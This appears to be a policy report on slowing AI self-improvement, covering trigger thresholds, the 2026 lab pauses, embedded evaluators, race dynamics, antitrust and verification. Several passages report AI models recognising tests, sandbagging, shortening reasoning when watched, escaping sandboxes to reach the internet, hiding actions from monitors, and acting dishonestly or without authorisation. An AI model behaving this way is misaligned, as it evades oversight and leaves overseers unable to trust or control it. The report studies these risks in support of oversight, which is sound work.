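Graded responses would make false alarms less harmful. The Institute for Security and Technology's three responses run naturally from closer monitoring to coordinated action to a pause. Closer monitoring takes few resources and interrupts nobody's research, so a fairly weak early sign could justify it. Coordinated action would need better evidence, and a pause better still. A leading indicator could then be useful even if it weren't reliable enough to justify stopping the whole industry.

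Developers could also make a trigger fire unless they can rule out that the threshold has been crossed. In August OpenAI held back work on Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical hacking ability, and weeks later it confirmed that Astra had. This standard would be very hard to meet for research speed, because the measurements are so imprecise. Anthropic might already fail it, since METR's researchers estimated that the pace there had doubled and believed that AI's help was much of the reason, according to WSOC-TV. Requiring developers to disprove a doubling would therefore amount to slowing down now, which the AI Futures Project recommends anyway.

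### Tests that models and companies can beat

A trigger that depends on a test is unreliable if the model can tell it is being tested, as Astra often could. Rodriguez reports that Astra wrote a much shorter chain of thought when testers told it that somebody was reading it. Capability thresholds are particularly vulnerable to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can, because a model that sandbagged on a research test could keep the trigger from firing. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed sandbagging among the areas for which OpenAI was still developing threat models and advanced evaluations.

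Records of a model's ordinary work are a useful check on its test scores. If a model does badly on research tests but its developer's staff hand it most of their experiments, something is wrong with the tests. To hide its ability, the model would have to underperform at work too, and it would then speed up the company's research less.

Companies have simpler ways around a test, because they decide when to run it, on which version of the model, and what counts as a new generation. A developer could keep its best model for internal use and let outsiders test only the ones it sells. Perplexity has this problem in its current form, because nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the calculation. OpenAI calculates the scores on text from its own internal codebase, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). In his reply to Amodei's second essay,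 Mowshowitz also doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that Meta or xAI would find hard to game if they wanted to.

OpenAI uses five criteria to choose which dangers to track, and one is that the danger is measurable. It judged that self-improvement met this criterion. But without a benchmark for research skill or a method for comparing generations of models, a sceptical outsider couldn't show that OpenAI had crossed its own threshold.

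### Gradual change with no clear line

The Institute for Security and Technology expects recursive self-improvement to come from many compounding improvements in models, their tools, the way agents coordinate, and the systems that connect them, rather than from a single breakthrough. On this view, there may never be a month when the situation looks clearly different from the month before.

Pachocki's figures illustrate how hard it is to choose a trigger level in advance, because small differences in score accompanied large changes in ability. On OpenAI's main measure, the logarithm of perplexity, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to solve open mathematics problems about 0.76.

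The scores also barely changed during a period of rapid progress. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released nearly three years apart, scored about the same. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A limit based on perplexity alone would not have been triggered in that time, but models would have approached it within months when pretraining began to improve again in 2026. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it has little held-out text to test on.

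Any threshold in a gradual process is arbitrary, like a speed limit, but it can still work if everyone knows what it is. Amodei's waiting period avoids part of the difficulty because it starts when a developer finishes training a significantly more capable model, so nobody has to establish that research has begun to speed up.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic delayed or stopped work several times in 2026, so there is already some evidence of what makes a developer act.

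| Date | What the company held back | Cause | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: release of Mythos | The model's ability to find and exploit security flaws | Release in June |
| Soon after that release | Anthropic: access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A US government order on national security grounds | After several weeks |
| August | OpenAI: deployment-focused reinforcement learning, its largest planned run, and much work on Astra | Escape from a sandbox, and possibly Critical hacking ability | Two weeks for most training; 28 August for the largest run |
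| August | Anthropic: external hacking evaluations and riskier reinforcement learning | Incidents involving its own agents | After several weeks |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | An agent in training reached the internet | Repairs and further attacks on the system |
| September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Dishonesty and unauthorised actions in tests | Cancelled |
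| November to January at the earliest | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | Protection against theft, and alignment | When Anthropic is satisfied |
| From November | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Weak misuse classifiers | When the classifiers improve |

The earliest of these delays probably hurt Anthropic the most. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing in October that holding back Mythos had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The Next Web calls it a paradox that the company then released the model and the White House shut it down. The government's order suspended access for all foreign nationals and apparently came after somebody got around the models' safeguards, according to Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*. It is the only halt on the list that somebody outside the company declared.

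Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, attributes OpenAI's August pause to an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox. The model escaped during internal hacking tests and reached outside systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The other cause was OpenAI's concern about how well Astra could hack. Anthropic's pause the same month followed incidents with its own agents. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused the riskier training environments for several weeks.

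Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry credited these pauses to the employees' July letter. A commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher asked whether this was a success for pacing, and added, "Next time let’s do it proactively before there’s any absurd loss of control events." So far, developers have mostly paused after such events.

The September pause had the clearest rules. In its safety case for the run, OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded. When an agent did reach it, OpenAI stopped the run and then all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes the conditions for resuming, which were that OpenAI prove it had closed the gap and that its own testers attack the system further.

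OpenAI resumed training after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In testing, teams of agents had found unknown software flaws that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet, though OpenAI said none of the routes was both trivial and hidden from its monitors. OpenAI judged for itself that it had met the conditions. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

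A developer can cancel a model without leaving a gap in its product line. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #188* that OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures and instead released GPT-6.1 Sol, a much cheaper model that OpenAI described as approaching Astra's quality.

None of the delays began because a measure of research speed crossed a threshold. OpenAI cited rapid progress in its internal research as one reason for stricter safeguards in August, but it named no measurement that had triggered them. Anthropic's filings come closest to reporting that such a threshold was crossed. Mowshowitz's *AI #193* quotes an amended prospectus in which the company warned that it might soon meet its threshold for automated research, and a later version reportedly said that it had. Under Anthropic's policy, meeting that threshold requires a delay only under conditions that depend on its rivals.

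The pretraining delay can't have been a response to METR's estimate of a doubled pace either, because Anthropic disclosed the delay in its prospectus of 26 October, before METR published its report. The 14-day waiting period is the only measure on either side aimed specifically at self-improvement, and Anthropic adopted it as an experiment, without saying that it was responding to any measurement.

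Developers stop work after incidents but not in response to statistics, because an incident has a date, people can see that something went wrong, and there is usually something to repair. OpenAI could resume once it had closed the gap in its network. A doubled pace of research has no fault that staff could fix in 11 days, so a developer that paused because of it would need another condition for resuming. A waiting period supplies that condition automatically, which may be why it has got further than a halt at a given speed.

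### How much time the proposed delays would gain

Häggström gives an upper estimate of the time Anthropic's 14-day rule would buy. He assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from the point at which people can no longer stop it. Waiting 14 days for each generation would buy 84 days. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for a law would buy 360 to 540 days. Häggström also assumes that no progress takes place during the waits and that nothing builds up for a developer to use afterwards. He calls these assumptions optimistic and says the real number of generations may be well below six.

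The AI Futures Project modelled the same rules and got much smaller numbers. In Lifland's median estimates, the 14-day wait delays AI that fully automates AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60-to-90-day wait delays the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The ranges around these medians are very wide, and the estimates assume that the longer wait begins in January 2027.

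Most of the difference comes from what developers do while they wait. People and older models carry on with the research, so a wait costs only the extra speed that the new model would have provided. Suppose the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as its predecessor did. In a 60-day wait, researchers do the work that they could have done in 40 days with the new model, so they lose 20 days. If W is the length of the wait and s is the speed-up from the new model,

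time lost per wait = W × (1 − 1/s)

Häggström's total is the extreme case, in which s is so large that work done without the new model hardly counts. The table compares it with the totals for two smaller values of s, for six waits that don't overlap.

| | 14-day wait | 60-to-90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Six full waits | 84 days | 360 to 540 days |
| Six waits, each new model 1.5 times as fast | 28 days | 120 to 180 days |
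| Six waits, each new model 1.2 times as fast | 14 days | 60 to 90 days |
| AI Futures median, full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months |
| AI Futures median, nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The close match is partly luck, since the AI Futures model doesn't start from six generations. But it shows that fairly ordinary assumptions are enough to shrink 84 days to a few weeks. The later milestone moves further, perhaps because more waits have passed by then and each new model probably contributes more to research than the one before. A shortage of chips would reduce the delay. If experiments have to queue for computing power, even a much better model adds little speed, so keeping it out of the research causes little delay.

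Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay gains the least time. The AI Futures model estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The gain is small because the delay happens once, while each model still adds only modestly to the speed of research, and other research continues. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is continuing small-scale internal research and development, so the delayed run can use whatever those experiments find. When Amodei calls six weeks "substantial", he is referring to Anthropic's position against its rivals, and a delay can take away a good part of a company's lead while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives.

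Besides delaying full automation, a 60-to-90-day waiting period would give people at least two months to examine each new model before it worked on its successor. In the meantime, Anthropic would put models it had found safe for internal use to work on security and safety research. Over six generations, the waiting periods would add up to 360 to 540 days of study, even if full automation arrived only two months later. The value of that study depends on whether evaluators can find a dangerous tendency in 60 days and whether anyone must act on what they find.

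A late trigger could easily use up all the time gained. If "several" means three, OpenAI's Critical test takes three months to confirm an acceleration, longer than the two months AI Futures expects to gain from the waiting period before full automation. The waiting periods therefore have to begin well before anyone has proved that research is accelerating, as Amodei's version does if Congress passes it in time.

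The waits would have to be much longer to gain the extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment research. By the same arithmetic, six waits would have to last about six months each to add a year if every new model made research 1.5 times as fast, or a year each if the speedup were 1.2 times. The agency in Amodei's proposal could extend the waiting period that far, but he hasn't said what evidence should lead it to do so. Larsen and Dean estimate that their research compute cap would gain about a year from the start and burden developers correspondingly more.

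## Would rivals comply, and who could check?

Waiting six months or a year for each new model would hurt a developer far more than any delay in 2026 did. No company is likely to accept such waits while its rivals carry on, and Anthropic has already withdrawn its promise to pause alone. An agreement could hold only if each company expected the others to keep it and stood to lose more than it gained by breaking it.

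### Why a willing company may still race

Suppose two companies, A and B, must each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers in the table are invented and stand for everything a company cares about, including its profits and the danger it would face from a careless race.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 0, B gets 7 |
| A races | A gets 7, B gets 0 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

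Company A prefers to slow down if company B does, because it then gets 8 by slowing down and 7 by racing. But if B races, A gets 3 by racing and nothing by slowing down, and A has to choose before it knows what B will do. If A thinks B will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 8p on average and racing is worth 7p + 3(1 − p). Slowing down is better only if p is above 75 percent. If each company is 70 percent sure that the other will slow down, both will race and get 3 instead of 8.

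More rivals make this harder. If A faces four of them, needs all four to slow down, and thinks they decide independently, it has to be about 93 percent sure that each one will.

For companies like these, reliable information is enough to get them to slow down. Once A can see that B has slowed down, A will too, without any threat of punishment. Anthropic described itself as this kind of company in June, when it said it expected to slow down if the other leading developers verifiably did so.

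A company might instead gain most by racing while its rival holds back. If racing alone is worth 10 rather than 7, A does better by racing whatever B does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Martin sees between Anthropic and OpenAI. Proof that B has slowed down no longer helps, because that is when A gains most from racing. The agreement needs a penalty for racing, and the next table shows what A can expect if the penalty is 8.

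| A's choice | If B slows down | If B races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 8 | 0 |
| Race, with no penalty | 10 | 3 |
| Race, with a 10 percent chance of being caught | 9.2 | 2.2 |
| Race, with a 50 percent chance of being caught | 6 | −1 |

At a 50 percent chance of detection, A should slow down regardless of what B does. At 10 percent, the same penalty does not change A's choice. The penalty would have to rise above 20 before A preferred to keep an agreement that B was keeping.

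Rivals can also punish a cheat themselves by resuming the race. Suppose the agreement runs for ten months, the payoffs are monthly, and B resumes as soon as it finds out that A has cheated. A gets 80 by complying. If B finds out after one month, A gets 10 for that month and 3 for each of the other nine, a total of 37. If B takes eight months, A gets 86, which is more than it would get by complying. This assumes that B can still compete after it resumes. If the self-improvement loop is strong, a head start of a few months could be permanent, and B would need to find out much sooner.

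Nobody knows the real payoffs. Martin notes that AI investment may account for as much as 2.5 percent of US economic output next year, so a decision that hurt the leading companies would probably hurt the whole economy. This gives companies a reason to race and makes severe penalties less believable, because the government imposing them would bear some of the cost.

### Embedded evaluators in practice

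Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. The idea comes from banking. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators station examiners inside it to spot trouble before it reaches the public. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic itself draws this comparison but admits it is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers over the bank, while an AI company chooses and invites its own evaluators.

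Outside review of Anthropic used to be more limited. For a 2025 review of the company's pilot risk report, METR worked from internal documents that Anthropic shared, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. An evaluator who works inside the company and has access to its systems can also look for evidence that nobody thought to offer.

#### The argument over publication

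Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. As of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

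Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Their worry about leaks has some basis. METR has disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys to public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

#### What Anthropic granted

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October in a post, "An update on independent evaluators". Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. The evaluators don't have access to customer data, legally privileged material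 or the models' architecture, though Clubic adds that Anthropic will generally try to share architectural details when they matter enough.

METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may then say publicly whether it thought a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

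Anthropic gives evaluators three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the lowest level, where evaluators carry out narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to removals they may challenge in public.

#### What OpenAI granted

Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study how AI models behave. Their access depends on what each evaluation needs and can include unreleased models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

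Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms under which Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't remove information merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

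Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose good partners and is glad it let them in, but he concludes that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as support for a later and weaker commitment, the White House accord, and did not mention Altman's pledge. A four-month visit limited to agreed topics can still produce valuable findings, but it is much less useful for checking a continuing promise, because the company knows when the visitors will leave.

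#### Complaints about the arrangement

The evaluators are six METR employees, and Anthropic's main internal platform runs about 30,000 agents at a time, or about 5,000 for each of them. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and wants the number of evaluators to grow as models become more capable.

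Evaluators' independence is another concern. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* reports that more than 200 scientists and researchers signed an open letter asking for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for evaluators against retaliation. It also reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the outside report on the Hugging Face attack, although the investigators said their main conclusions had survived. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR asked for private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about removals and limits on access.

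For pacing, what the evaluators are asked to study may matter more than how many there are. According to ITPro, OpenAI's four evaluators will assess alignment, monitoring and the quality of the company's tests. None of these assessments is meant to establish how fast OpenAI's research is moving or how much computing power it uses to make models more capable. METR's access at Anthropic would probably be enough to check the 14-day waiting period, since the team could look up what staff had used a new model for, but Anthropic hasn't said whether anyone outside the company checks it.

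An evaluator with teams at two rival companies could also confirm to each that the other was complying, without revealing trade secrets. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Banning evaluators from working at two companies at once would protect trade secrets, but it would also prevent the comparison most needed for an agreement between rivals.

### What rival companies agreed to in September

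Evaluators can check only what a company has promised, and most of Amodei's rivals promised very little. Altman agreed that the industry needs to pace frontier development and offered to admit evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India points out that Musk named no policy and that neither reply endorsed Amodei's whole plan.

Accounts of Google's position differ. Martin counts its leaders among those who agreed with Amodei within a day, and a lawsuit names Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as one of them. Outlook India reports that Google DeepMind did not endorse a slowdown and that Google's leaders continued to stress acceleration. Hassabis may have shared the concern without committing the company to anything. Google DeepMind has started a double-blind evaluation programme, in which the testers don't know whose model they are testing. The blinding keeps a company's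 reputation from influencing the results, but the evaluations can't show how the company uses the model in its own research.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not endorse a general slowdown. In September, two of the five large American developers made a commitment that an outsider could check, which was to allow inspection. In the payoff example, a friendly reply on social media should barely raise a rival's estimate of p, because the sender loses nothing by going back on it.

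### Why competition law may forbid a shared limit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make them in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers across the country. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that a coordinated slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable, and that rivals are not allowed to "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They say the public replies of 12 September amount to an agreement to slow down, and cite the employees' July letter as a sign that it was already forming.

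Under US antitrust law, it is generally risky for competitors to agree to limit what they produce, even for a good cause. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' defence that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The AI companies had coordinated little, and can answer that they never agreed on anything definite. That may be a good defence in court.

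The Associated Press reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by its own decision. In the payoff example, however, two companies that are willing to slow down end up racing because they decide separately. The law as the plaintiffs understand it would therefore permit only restraint that each company decides on alone, which is the hardest kind to sustain.

Some kinds of coordination probably carry less antitrust risk than others. If companies agreed on a method for testing models, each could still build what it likes. OpenAI's proposed ceiling on capability looks much riskier, because rivals would be agreeing not to offer a better product. A shared waiting period falls somewhere in between, since it would delay future products without capping their quality. If Congress imposed any of these measures, the companies would no longer need to agree among themselves.

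Amodei wrote that the government need not take part in talks between the companies, but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The White House accord doesn't appear to provide such a waiver. Its signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards, and the law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that even these meetings could raise antitrust concerns.

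### The White House accord and existing laws

The Trump administration has relied mainly on voluntary arrangements. In June, the president ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that leading developers met officials at the White House in August to clear up confusion about the rules, and that the government then kept the rules private, which annoyed smaller companies.

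On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, and stop them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any problems
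- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors

The accord covers training, so it applies to work that the public never sees. But it doesn't limit the speed of research, and the risks it names are in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a common auditor or specify a testing method, so each company can choose both. Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it adds no legal requirement. The text says only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology develops (The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). Zuckerberg praised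 the accord two weeks after resisting calls for a slowdown, which suggests that he didn't expect it to slow Meta down.

Two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, go further by covering internal use of AI models, though Dean Ball's objection about checking compliance applies to both. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Illinois now requires safety audits, and California passed laws in October to validate AI auditors. These measures could begin to make compliance easier to check.

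The EU's code of practice is based on the AI Act, whose preamble excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before putting them on the market. This exclusion may apply to a new model during the months when the company uses it only to develop its successor.

### Bills in Congress and the power to stop training

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Two bills from July came closest to the developers' proposals.

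The FRONTIER Act would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding their own obligations in these areas. One of its sponsors proposed on 19 November to let stronger state laws stand, but she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

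The AI Kill Switch Act has more force. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident, and would require companies to keep the ability to do so. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that defied an order for a year would owe up to $7.3 billion, less than 1 percent of the nearly $1 trillion at which investors valued Anthropic earlier in the year. The fine alone might not deter a company that expected to gain much more than that by racing.

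The bill would also miss most of what happens during self-improvement. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that it applies to systems offered to other people and covers only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack, two weeks before the bill appeared, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. To be covered, a system must also have earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Read literally, that would exempt every newly trained model, including one already being used to develop its successor.

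Neither bill, as its supporters describe it, would let an agency refuse permission for a training run, and the companies disagree about whether an agency should have that power. Amodei's November outline would let the government block training or internal deployment. OpenAI's June blueprint would not have let CAISI block even a public release, though the company has since called for rules that could slow or stop development.

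An agency that can block a training run can remove the reward for racing, whereas a fine only reduces it, and a rich enough company can pay. The agency can also act before the model exists, which matters if the danger begins when staff first use the model internally. But officials would have to judge the model from a forecast of its abilities, and a wrong decision could give a rival months of advantage with no benefit to safety. They might also favour a company with friends in government. Amodei proposes an administrative process as a safeguard, but it would delay a developer that was waiting to start. An automatic waiting period would give officials fewer decisions to make, and so fewer chances to abuse their power.

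Stronger rules may soon have more political support. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Representative Ted Lieu, who sponsored the kill-switch bill, joins the House Democratic leadership in January. But Trump remains president, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any new law as uncertain. A federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October has 120 days, until early February, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

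### The American lead and talks with China

American law can't bind Chinese developers. The American and Chinese governments agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI, in addition to the incident hotline that Amodei praised. If a swarm of agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese servers, a hotline could help convince Beijing quickly that the attack was an accident. But neither country could use it to learn how fast the other's research was moving.

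The larger the American lead, the longer a secret Chinese programme could run undetected before China caught up. With a six-month lead, the low end of Amodei's estimate, the United States would probably still be ahead if it discovered the programme after three months. If discovery took eight months, China might already have overtaken it.

Mowshowitz thinks the American lead over China is larger than Amodei suggests, especially in the ability to advance the frontier. A follower can study published methods and train on the outputs of better models, which makes catching up easier than making new discoveries. If he is right, Chinese developers would slow down as they caught up with a paused American industry, and the United States would lose less by pausing than its lead in months suggests.

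Amodei wants to lengthen the lead with three bills on chip exports and chip security, and Congress may tighten export controls in the year-end defence bill. Lau and colleagues report that one reason for the push is allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. If that is true, chips can go untracked after a lawful sale in another country, and sales records alone would not support an agreement between the two powers.

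### What outsiders could verify

Large training runs are hard to hide because they need so much electricity. A run of 10^27 operations over 90 days would need about 320,000 chips if each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is realistic for an Nvidia H100. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including networking and cooling, they would draw around 480 megawatts, roughly half the output of a large nuclear reactor. Satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and substations of such a site, and its electricity supplier will know how much power it uses.

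An experiment a hundredth of that size needs only about 3,200 chips and 5 megawatts, so a company could run it in an ordinary data centre. Better algorithms also shrink the large runs. If training became ten times as efficient, a developer could produce the same model with 48 megawatts. Remote verification is therefore better at detecting large new models built with today's methods than the research that would make those methods obsolete.

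| What to check | Evidence from outside | Evidence that needs access |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a data centre | Satellite images, power supply, cooling | Inspection of the site |
| Number of advanced chips | Manufacturing, sales and customs records | Serial numbers and spot checks |
| Whether chips are training models or serving customers | Very little | Job logs, compared with network traffic and power use |
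| Whether a new model is working on its successor | Almost none | Records of who used the model and for what |
| Discovery of better algorithms | Almost none, until a better model appears | Code, experiment records and interviews |

The power supply shows what a company could do with its chips, but not what it is doing. A data centre serving customers at full capacity can look much the same from above as one training a model. To tell them apart, inspectors need the company's job logs and a way to establish that the logs are complete. They could compare the total hours in the logs with the number of chips and the electricity used. A large gap would suggest hidden work, but this check would miss capability research labelled as customer traffic, because those hours would still appear in the logs.

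How a company uses its models internally is even harder to check. The same model can help a customer with a spreadsheet and help a researcher design its successor, on the same chips and within the same hour. Telling these uses apart would require a record of each request or a person who saw the work. Evaluators embedded at a cooperating American company could read the records and watch the work. The United States and China have no agreement to let inspectors into each other's companies, and an inspector who could read such records would also see much of what each country most wants to protect.

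Algorithms leave the least evidence. A researcher can carry an important idea to another company or country in memory, and a developer can keep one secret until a finished model reveals it. Employees are often the only people who know about such an idea. The American Leadership in AI Act, a bill from April 2026, includes support for AI whistleblowers, and the draft agreement on superintelligence would also rely on them. Chinese employees who reported a secret research programme to foreign inspectors would probably run far greater risks than American ones.
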